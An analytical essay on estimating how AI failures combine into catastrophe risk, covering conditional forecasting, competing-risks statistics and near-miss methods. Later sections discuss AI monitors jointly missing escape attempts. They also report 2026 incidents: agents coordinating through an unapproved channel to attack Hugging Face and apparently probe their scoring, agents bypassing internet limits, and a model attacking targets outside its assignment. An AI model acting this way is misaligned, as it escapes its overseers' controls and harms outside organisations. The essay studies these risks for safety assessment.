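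For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

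This comparison was not quite fair. FRI had already filtered its own questions, partly using answers from the same superforecasters, while the popular questions were included because many people had answered them. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting sites aren't trying to maximise this kind of informativeness. Still, the result suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter for extinction risk.

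### Value of information

FRI measures informativeness by value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to reduce her uncertainty about the final outcome. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero for an event that is certain or impossible and highest at 50%:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If U is the catastrophe and c is the event in the question, then

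$$\text{VOI} = H(P(U)) - P(c)\,H(P(U \mid c)) - P(\text{not } c)\,H(P(U \mid \text{not } c))$$

An event that would completely change a forecaster's mind has a low VOI if she is almost certain it won't happen. A forecaster whose initial probability is close to 0% also has little uncertainty to remove. FRI therefore divides VOI by H(P(U)), the highest value VOI can have, to get a percentage that is easier to compare between people.

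The table applies this to the version of the running example where the failures tend to coincide. In the last two rows, the risk with both failures is 10% instead of 40%, so the risks simply add.

| Risk with both failures | Question | Risk if yes | Risk if no | VOI, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Will a developer lose control? | 22.5% | 0.6% | 31% |
| 40% | Will both failures happen? | 40% | 1.1% | 38% |
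| 10% | Will a developer lose control? | 7.5% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 10% | Will both failures happen? | 10% | 1.1% | 11% |

Value of information (VOI) is useful for choosing questions, but a high VOI score isn't evidence that risks interact, because a loss of control is informative even when the interaction contrast is zero.

Most of FRI's questions scored below 5%, though two averaged 10% and 15% among the experts. Single answers had a large effect on the superforecasters' averages. Their top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of something important, such as their bank accounts or an election. It averaged 3.55%, but one superforecaster's score was 25%. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the ninefold advantage for 2030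 questions would be roughly sixfold.

### Questions that are already combinations

The superforecasters' top-rated question overall scored 6.34%, again because of one strong opinion. The question has two main conditions. AI systems must kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone in control intending it, and a panel of experts must then find that the world's response has barely reduced the chance of it happening again. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance and thought on average that it would make extinction 23 times as likely.

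This combines a harmful failure with a failed defence, but the 23 doesn't show how much the combination matters. Perhaps a million deaths would be just as alarming if governments responded well. To find out, FRI would have had to ask about that case separately. Even then, the usual comparison would be impossible, because governments can't respond ineffectually to a disaster that never happened.

One of the questions the experts rated highest also combined heavy spending on AI, agreement among experts that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. Of the 25 interview questions about alignment, McCaslin and colleagues count ten that join different themes, eight of them with "and". They argue that nobody can tell whether the combined value of a question's parts is "additive, synergistic, or antagonistic" without knowing how they are related.

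### The survey of sixteen scenarios

FRI asked about combinations in a follow-up survey. Seven superforecasters considered four high-scoring questions about the million deaths, people losing access to services, the feasibility of pathogens that could cause extinction, and a costly shutdown of a power-seeking AI. The possible answers combine into 16 scenarios. Each forecaster estimated the probability of every scenario and the risk of extinction in it, which makes 31 independent numbers per person.

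The average risk of extinction was 0.94%. It was 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. The forecasters gave a 2.82% chance that the pathogen and death events would both happen, regardless of the other two, and a 6.21% risk of extinction if they did.

The survey collected everything needed to measure interaction, but McCaslin and colleagues don't report an interaction contrast. In their appendix, they describe the aim as finding out whether the events were correlated and how much independent information each provided. The rise from an average risk of 0.94% to 6.21% with both events doesn't establish an interaction, because the risk with both would also be above average if their effects simply added. With neither event, the risk was about half the average, or 0.47%. The contrast for this pair is therefore positive only if the risk with pathogens alone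 and the risk with deaths alone add up to less than 6.21% + 0.47%, or about 6.7%. FRI has released the survey data, so somebody could calculate the contrast.

Anyone who does so should multiply each forecaster's probability for a scenario by their risk before averaging. FRI averaged the probabilities and the risks separately. Suppose one forecaster gives a double failure a 20% chance and a 10% risk of catastrophe, and another gives it a 2% chance and a 70% risk. Its contributions to the total are then 2% and 1.4%, an average of 1.7%. Multiplying the average chance by the average risk gives 11% × 40% = 4.4%. Something similar may have happened here, because two of the seven forecasters had raised their estimates since the main survey and the other five hadn't changed theirs, which implies an average of at most about 0.8%, not 0.94%.

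The sample is also narrow. The eight superforecasters all started with estimates of 1% or less, and they had already debated concerned experts in another FRI project. The experts never took the combinations survey because it required too much of their time. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version of the question series, pairs extinction with each of the four events separately, which isn't enough to calculate an interaction no matter how many people answer.

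### Conditions that never occur

Forecasters improve by learning when they were wrong, but nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes a market on Tesla's share price that cancels every bet unless the company fires Elon Musk. Organisers would likewise have to cancel a bet on the risk of catastrophe after a double failure unless both failures occurred. In the running example, they would have to cancel it 90% of the time.

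Cancellation also weakens the incentive to think carefully. Under the Brier score, a common penalty based on the squared error, a forecaster who believes the risk is 40% but reports 10% expects to lose an extra 0.3², or 0.09 points. If her forecast is scored only when a condition occurs, and that condition has a 10% chance of occurring, the expected loss falls to 0.009. Forecasters therefore have the least incentive to think carefully about the rarest combinations, which may take the most effort. The incentive is weaker still if the catastrophe might leave nobody to pay them.

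Only one of the four scenarios for two failures can happen in any given period. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar problem in measuring the VOI of real events. Once an event has or hasn't happened, we can see how a prediction market reacted, but not how it would have reacted to the other outcome. *CruxBench* therefore averages over many questions. If traders in the running example learned that a developer had lost control, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise from 5% to 22.5%, a change worth 0.26 bits of information. If they learned that it hadn't, the estimate would fall to 0.6%, worth 0.05 bits. Neither outcome alone shows the true VOI of 0.09 bits, but the average over many similar cases would be close to it.

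That works for market questions that resolve within months. For AI catastrophe, the usual substitute is a short-run question related to the long-run one, such as FRI's 2030 questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people for new extinction estimates once the answers are known. This would test whether they change their minds in the way they predicted, but not whether they were right to change them.

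Researchers could ask forecasters about combinations of milder failures. For example, forecasters could predict how long a developer would take to shut down a malfunctioning system during a major cyberattack and during a quiet week. If malfunctions and cyberattacks each occurred in 20% of months, and both occurred in 10%, researchers could score the forecasts on about 12 months with both problems over ten years. As with copulas, though, forecasts that are accurate for mild failures may not be accurate for severe ones.

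### Conditional forecasts are not causal effects

Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of very high Crocs sales at 10% if the president signs a law that encourages people to dress well, and at 5% if he doesn't. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* uses this example to show that the law need not cause the higher sales. Perhaps the president will sign it only if sales are already rising. The market estimates P(sales | law), but someone deciding whether to sign needs P(sales | do(law)), the probability of very high sales if the decision itself causes the law to pass.

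FRI's results probably contain a case of this. The superforecasters thought extinction would be *less* likely if nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that there was probably no AGI at all.

The same problem can distort an estimate of an interaction. If a forecaster takes a double failure as a sign of an arms race, part of her 40% reflects danger that preventing the crisis wouldn't remove. FRI didn't restrict its trees to causal links, which is fine for choosing warning signs but not for choosing policies.

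If an assessor asks forecasters to imagine that only the crisis changes and everything else stays the same, nobody can score their answers, because no such world will ever exist. Conditional forecasts would estimate a policy's effect if officials chose at random whether to adopt it, but no government will start a military crisis at random. It is more practical to include the suspected common cause in the question, for example by asking for each risk with and without an arms race. With one such cause, forecasters must give 15 numbers for two failures instead of 7.

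### Small probabilities and incoherent answers

McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence on how best to elicit conditional forecasts, and that nobody knows whether such forecasts are accurate. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years. They cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts did better than simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, but were much less accurate than over short periods. Those forecasts weren't about combinations of events that had never happened.

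Many of FRI's superforecasters at first gave inconsistent answers. For example, a person might put the chance of extinction at 0.25% but imply a 0.5% chance that it follows one particular event. The survey software detected such answers and prompted people to revise them. Similar checks on the seven answers in the running example could test whether the joint probability is within its bounds and whether the scenarios' probabilities add up to the forecaster's own total.

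Passing these checks doesn't make an answer accurate, or even stable. For the 2030 questions, the VOI scores from the one-minute and 20-minute rounds had a correlation of 0.03, although the same people answered both about two months apart. Longer thought may have improved the answers, and FRI had reworded some questions between rounds, so the low correlation isn't all noise. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but one forecaster's extreme score on the million-deaths question probably accounts for much of it.

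Errors in small probabilities matter especially here because the interaction contrast is a difference between several of them. Suppose a forecaster gives the running example's figures of 5% for each failure alone and 40% for both together. If the true figures are 10%, 10% and 20%, each estimate is off by a factor of 2 and the contrast is zero. Ord warned that his own estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, so errors of this size are quite possible. The assessor should therefore ask for ranges and check whether the contrast stays positive at their unfavourable ends.

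### Structured panels

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified version of the Delphi method, is one way to get more careful answers from a group. Each expert first researches the question and gives a private estimate. The group then compares estimates and discusses the reasons for them, and each expert privately gives a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree.

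Murray and colleagues use this protocol to estimate the steps in AI-enabled attacks. They ask for a most likely value and a range for each number, then run simulations to see how the uncertainty affects the total.

The discussion could be especially useful for combinations. If one expert puts the risk after a double failure at 40% and another at 8%, they may disagree about whether the emergency response would still work. Or the second may have misread the question and assumed that the crisis was already over. Averaging the two numbers in a private survey would hide the reason they differ. But discussion can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, and it takes time that FRI's experts were already reluctant to give. An assessor might have to limit it to three or four combinations and choose those some other way.

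### AI forecasters

Large language models (LLMs) don't get tired, so an assessor could ask one for all 63 numbers about five failures. Few people know both AI and a particular area of risk well, so Murray and colleagues explore using LLMs as estimators after comparing their answers with those of human experts.

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median human forecast in a real tournament. In 2026, Dai and colleagues found that the strongest model's own forecasts were still less accurate than market prices on their market questions, with a Brier score of 0.195 compared with 0.116 (lower is better). The market may have had an advantage because traders can react to news as it arrives.

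Their main test was whether models could find informative questions, a task for which FRI needed two dozen interviews. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, eight models each proposed one question that would resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers then measured how far the market moved when the answer became known. Even the three best models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (r = 0.90), so newer models may do better. But the benchmark rewards questions that move a market within weeks, and a warning sign of an AI catastrophe decades away might not move any market.

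Incoherence is a bigger obstacle for combinations. Researchers have been testing LLM forecasters for it since at least *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), whose tests include conditional probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes contradictions as typical of LLM forecasters, because users usually ask about each event separately. In its example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Asking about failures separately could likewise produce a 10% chance of two failures together but only an 8% chance of one of them.

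As with SMIC, a program could make those numbers consistent but couldn't identify which was wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* proposes examining the evidence and reasoning the model gave for each forecast. If the model reached 8% by considering only peacetime failures, the 8% is the number to change. An assessor can also ask a human forecaster for her reasons, but few people would write them out for 63 forecasts.

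## What can be estimated without a record of catastrophes

Forecasts about a double failure are hard to check because nobody has seen one end in catastrophe. They involve two unknowns, how often partial failures coincide (J) and how often the coincidence ends in catastrophe (p₁₁). In a world without catastrophes, people can still learn a good deal about J, but much less about p₁₁.

### What the separate probabilities rule out

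The limits on conditional probabilities in a cross-impact matrix follow from limits on J itself, called the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

$$\max\big(0,\ P(A)+P(B)-1\big) \le J \le \min\big(P(A),\ P(B)\big)$$

In the running example, J must lie between 0 and 20%. If A and B were independent, J would be 4%, near the bottom of that range. For rarer failures, the value under independence is even closer to the bottom. If A and B each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, J could be as high as 1 in 1,000, but under independence it would be one in a million. Someone who wrongly assumes independence can therefore overestimate J only slightly, but may underestimate it by a factor of 1,000.

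Now suppose an assessor knows every number in the running example except J and p₁₁. About p₁₁ she knows only that a second failure doesn't make the first one safer, so it is at least 5%. The total risk is

$$R = 2\% + J\,(p_{11} - 10\%)$$

This can be anything from 1% to 20%. It is 1% if the failures always coincide and the second adds no danger, and 20% if they always coincide and always end in catastrophe. Further evidence narrows the range:

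| What the assessor knows | J | p₁₁ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0–20% | 5–100% | 1–20% |
| The failures tend to coincide | 4–20% | 5–100% | 1–20% |
| J is 10% | 10% | 5–100% | 1.5–11% |
| J is 10%, and the pair is at least as bad as the additive prediction | 10% | 10–100% | 2–11% |
| As above, and at least half of double failures end safely | 10% | 10–50% | 2–6% |
| J is 10% and p₁₁ is 40% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

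Learning that the failures tend to coincide doesn't narrow the range, because they always coincide at both ends of it. Measuring J does narrow it, and would do so most if J turned out to be small. With J at 1%, the total would lie between 1.95% and 2.9%, and the assessor could stop without learning more about p₁₁.

### Records that stop at the first failure

Coincidences are hard to count when records end too early, as many do. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, studied this problem for an animal exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which it would kill the animal if there were no other causes. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and which cause it belonged to.

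Tsiatis proved that independent survival times can reproduce any data of this kind exactly. To find them, take the rate at which surviving animals die of each cause at each age, and treat it as that cause's own hazard rate:

$$r_j^*(t) = \frac{-Q_j'(t)}{\sum_i Q_i(t)}$$

Qⱼ(t) is the probability that an animal survives to age t and later dies of cause j. A model that assumes the causes are independent can always fit the data perfectly, even when they are strongly dependent. Tsiatis warns researchers not to treat a good fit as confirmation of independence.

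His example has two causes, with

$$P(Y_1 > t_1,\ Y_2 > t_2) = e^{-0.1t_1 - 0.2t_2 - \delta t_1 t_2}$$

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two potential survival times and δ sets the dependence between them. If the first cause acted alone, 61% of animals would survive to age 5, whatever δ is. A researcher who assumes independence would calculate 47% if δ is 0.02 and 17% if it is 0.1. She would get these wrong answers even with unlimited data and no mistakes in her arithmetic.

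The same thing can happen with AI failures. If developers withdraw their systems after the first failure, the records of many comparable histories would all end there. In the earlier model of two successive waits, first failures arrive at a rate of 4% a year, and half of them are losses of control. The records would look the same whether the other failure would then have arrived at a rate of zero, 2% or 10% a year, but the chance of both failures within ten years would be zero, 3.3% or 12.8% respectively.

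The earlier test for a hidden common cause checks whether first failures tend to come early. It assumes that the underlying rates are constant, but independent failures whose rates fall over time also tend to come early. In the example with hidden competitive pressure, both failures occur within ten years 12.8% of the time. Independent failures with falling rates would produce identical records of first failures, but both would occur within ten years only 3.3% of the time.

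### Data and assumptions that would help

The simplest remedy is to keep recording after the first failure. *A New Parametric Accelerated Failure Time Model for Semi‐Competing Risks Data* deals with medical studies in which researchers can observe a disease and a later death in the same person, but can't observe a disease that would have developed after the death. AI assessors are in a better position with partial failures, because they can still observe a loss of control after a crisis, or a crisis after a loss of control, and only a catastrophe has to end the record. But someone has to keep watching, and a company investigating a system it lost control of may have no reason to note what was happening between governments that month.

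Measured differences between cases can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), by Heckman and Honoré, shows when such differences overturn Tsiatis's result. According to *Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, a set of notes on the paper, part of the proof makes one cause of failure vanishingly rare while holding the other fixed, so that the other can be observed almost undisturbed. The measured conditions must vary enough to do this for each cause separately, and they must multiply the hazard rates in a regular way. For AI, this would require a set of otherwise similar histories in which military crises ranged from almost impossible to almost constant.

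*Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (Shih, Lo and Wilke, 2026) shows that if two measured conditions affect the same failure and no others, researchers can find the ratio of their effects without knowing how the failures depend on each other. For example, they could learn whether extra monitoring or slower deployment does more to delay losses of control, provided that neither affects military crises. This would help a developer choose between the two, but researchers couldn't calculate J from it.

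The remaining option is to assume something about the dependence. If the copula is fully specified, first-failure data determine how often each failure would occur by itself. But *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) points out that the joint distribution stays unknown even if researchers know both separate distributions completely, unless they assume the copula belongs to one of some restricted families. Shih and colleagues say that any restriction strong enough to give more informative results is untestable.

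Without such a restriction, we can only calculate bounds. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, start from a set of bounds that Peterson introduced. In the example above, 33% of histories have a first failure within ten years, and in half of those it is a loss of control. The chance of losing control within ten years if no crisis ever came first is at least 16.5%, because that is the share of histories in which loss of control is the first failure. It is at most 33%, because every history with an early crisis might also have had a loss of control within the ten years if the crisis hadn't come first.

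### What harmless double failures show

Suppose the record does contain double failures, all of which ended safely. If each double failure independently has probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance that n of them all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval, which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with no recorded side effects, where authors are tempted to write that the drug was safe.

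One harmless double failure shows only that p₁₁ is below 95%. Six lower the limit to 39%, just low enough to reject the running example's 40%. It would take 29 to lower the limit below 10%, where the interaction contrast would no longer be positive.

Only double failures count as trials for estimating p₁₁, since a year without one provides no evidence about it. A short record is weak evidence even for the overall annual risk. Four years without an AI catastrophe, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT, put the upper limit at 53% a year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* finds a much lower limit for natural risks, because our species has survived them for so long. By the rule of three, 200,000 years of survival imply an annual risk below about 1 in 67,000. The paper leaves out human-made risks, which our ancestors mostly didn't face.

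*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm. This matters more for J than for p₁₁, because a brief loss of control would be easier to miss than a catastrophe. And the trials must resemble the case of interest. Thirty harmless double failures with the systems of 2026 might provide little evidence about a far more capable system in 2035.

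### Whether survivors' records mislead

If some double failures kill everybody, only the harmless ones can appear in anyone's records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that such records make catastrophes look too rare. They write P for the chance that a catastrophe struck in some past period and Q for the chance that humanity would survive it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share that contain the catastrophe is

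$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, this is 9.1%, so the catastrophe is 5.5 times as likely as it looks to the survivors. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues would have no confidence in historical estimates for events that are certain to kill everyone. In the running example, if every catastrophe caused extinction, survivors would find a double failure in 6.3% of past periods instead of 10%, and their records would understate J by a factor of 1.6.

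Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. A commenter called trammell gives a worked example under Rose (2024), a forum post of the same title about the paper. The yearly risk of a fatal supervolcano is either 50% or 10%, and at first both are equally likely. Somebody still alive in the second year should lower the probability that the yearly risk is 50% to 36%. She would make the same update if the danger were rain and the first day had been dry. In both cases it would be a mistake to read a past frequency of zero as a probability of zero, and starting with a reasonable prior belief and updating it avoids this.

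Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the existence of other planets can change the answer slightly, from 35.7% to 38.5%, under one theory of how people should reason about their own existence. After further discussion, he was mostly persuaded that a large effect would require an odd choice of which observers to count. *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that survivors' estimates can be too low on average across many simulated histories, but argues that an individual observer shouldn't adjust her own estimate for this bias.

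Thomas's side seems right that an assessor should lower her estimate of p₁₁ after harmless double failures. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that p₁₁ is 40% and a 50% probability that it is 10%. Her probability for the higher value falls to 40% after one harmless double failure and to 8% after six. If the anthropic shadow were complete, it would have to stay at 50% however many double failures humanity survived. The dispute also matters less for AI than for asteroids, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves plenty of people to record it, and there are hardly any past double failures to interpret.

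### Near misses at nuclear plants

The nuclear industry estimates the chance of a meltdown mainly from events that stopped short of one. In 1978, Harold Lewis's review group criticised the Reactor Safety Study and recommended more analysis of operating experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its accident sequence precursor programme the next year. By then, it had an example of a near miss followed by a partial meltdown at another plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the situation. They closed a second valve in time. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake after the same kind of failure, and the reactor partly melted.

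Analysts in the programme put a real event into a model of the plant. They treat whatever failed in the event as failed, and give whatever worked its normal chance of failing, because it might not work next time. The result is the conditional probability of core damage given the event. The event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Analysts estimated about six in a thousand for a second event at Davis-Besse, in 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in one part of the reactor vessel's lid. They also calculate the probability for periods when important equipment was out of order, even if nothing happened.

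Applying the nuclear method to AI would include the interaction in the assessment of a single incident. Suppose a developer in the running example loses control of a system in peacetime and regains it. An analyst who takes the peace as given would score the incident at 5%. An analyst using the nuclear method would count the peace as something that went right but might not have, and would score the incident at 22.5%, the figure calculated earlier for a loss of control with or without a crisis.

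That calculation uses p₁₁ as an input, so it can't also be evidence for p₁₁. Nuclear analysts have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they know how the parts connect. AI assessors have neither the records nor that knowledge for a neural network. Jackson and colleagues describe how assessors could still use a Bayesian network to update their estimates with evidence from incidents, capability tests and red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

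### Errors that models share

Researchers can measure some common causes without waiting for an incident. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

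This should concern any developer who plans to have one company's model check another's. However, the 60% covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it isn't the joint probability that both fail. If two monitors each miss 10% of escape attempts, both could miss the same attempt anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, and the rate at which wrong answers agree doesn't show where in that range the true figure lies.

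A developer could measure how often both monitors miss the same attempt by testing them on the same simulated escape attempts. If 6% get past both, against the 1% expected if the monitors failed independently, the beta factor is about 0.58. A few thousand attempts would give a fairly precise estimate, but it might be too low for a real escape, since a capable system could look for attempts that both monitors miss.

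### What crisis exercises can measure

In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The report afterwards concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not enough for such an emergency, so the exercise revealed this weakness without an actual pandemic.

Organisers can also assign a simulated military crisis at random, which no government would do with a real one. In the version of the running example with an emergency response, an uncontrolled system leads to catastrophe 40% of the time if the response fails. If the response failed in 12 of 20 exercises in which a loss of control happened during a simulated crisis, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from 36% to 81%, which would put p₁₁ between 14% and 32%. With J at 10%, the total risk would then be between 2.4% and 4.2%, a much narrower range than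 the 1.5% to 11% from knowing J alone.

But the exercise measures only the response. The modeller supplied the 40% chance of catastrophe without a response, and if it were really 80%, p₁₁ would be twice as high. Players also know that the crisis isn't real, and organisers can't reproduce weeks of exhaustion in a two-day event. The results are probably most useful for comparisons, such as how much worse teams do when their senior officials are busy elsewhere.

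### The incidents of 2026

The most serious AI precursor so far is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation scored them.

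If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of taking part, about 12 would have taken part. It is therefore unsafe to rely on misbehaviour being rare and scattered among copies of a model. We can't tell from the incident why so many acted together. They shared a model and a task, which is a common cause of their behaviour, but they also exchanged messages, so some may have drawn in others. About 500 agents didn't join, so copies of one model don't always act alike.

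We can learn much less about catastrophe from the breach. It counts as one incident, despite involving 1,200 agents, because the agents weren't independent. As a single loss of control that ended without catastrophe, it shows by the usual rule that p₁₀ is below 95%. It can't be used to calibrate p₁₁, because it didn't coincide with a military crisis. The delay in identifying the source is more informative. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A delay like that during a tense week between two nuclear powers would give each side time to suspect the other.

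Other incidents from the year have a similar pattern. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations in evaluations dating back to April. The evaluations were misconfigured, so the shared cause lay at least partly in the testing rather than in one model. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, describes OpenAI agents probing US government websites during the summer. Such probing comes close to linking the two failures in the running example, because a government might mistake it for a foreign attack. No crisis followed, but one case isn't enough to estimate how likely that mistake is.

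The response to these incidents also shows that failures prompt precautions, although the first precautions didn't prevent another failure a month later. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause.

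Controlled tests have an advantage over these incidents because the testers know how many times nothing went wrong. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. A rate estimated from one model could therefore be almost five times too low for a later one, even before accounting for other failures that might be happening at the same time.

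### Whether to leave the interaction out

Some modellers think a risk model should leave out any term that nobody can estimate. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in their fault tree for this reason, and Murray and colleagues avoid steps that the rest of an attack would depend on. Guessing a term can also cause a larger error than omitting it. In the running example, leaving out a contrast of 0.3 makes the total 3 points too low when J is 10%. Guessing 0.8 would make it 5 points too high, and the result would look carefully calculated.

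The reply is that a calculation can't leave the term blank. Omitting the interaction from the formula for R sets the contrast to zero, which is a guess like any other. *HACSurv* (2024) makes this point about survival models that leave out dependence. They assume independence, whether or not anyone says so, and their estimates are badly biased if the risks are in fact dependent. (*HACSurv* also claims that its own method can closely approximate the true copula, but by Tsiatis's theorem it can do that only with help from its assumptions.)

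Assuming the contrast is zero isn't neutral here either. If the assessor knows only that p₁₁ is between 5% and 100%, the contrast is between −0.05 and 0.9, so zero is near the bottom of its range. Leaving the contrast out can overstate the risk by at most 1 percentage point but understate it by up to 18.

The argument for omission is a good reason not to publish a single invented number, but it doesn't justify publishing 2% as the total risk. The assessor can give the range and say which unknown makes it so wide. She can safely leave out a combination if its upper bound is too small to affect the decision, as when J is 1% and the regulator would accept any total below 3%.

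Even a range as wide as 1% to 20% can be useful. It is enough for a regulator who tolerates at most 0.5% to conclude that the risk is too high. It can also help identify policies that work whatever the unknown numbers are. For example, preventing every military crisis would leave a total risk of 1% for any values of J and p₁₁, as long as it didn't change how often developers lose control. We would know the remaining risk even though the policy could have reduced it by anywhere from 0 to 19 points.
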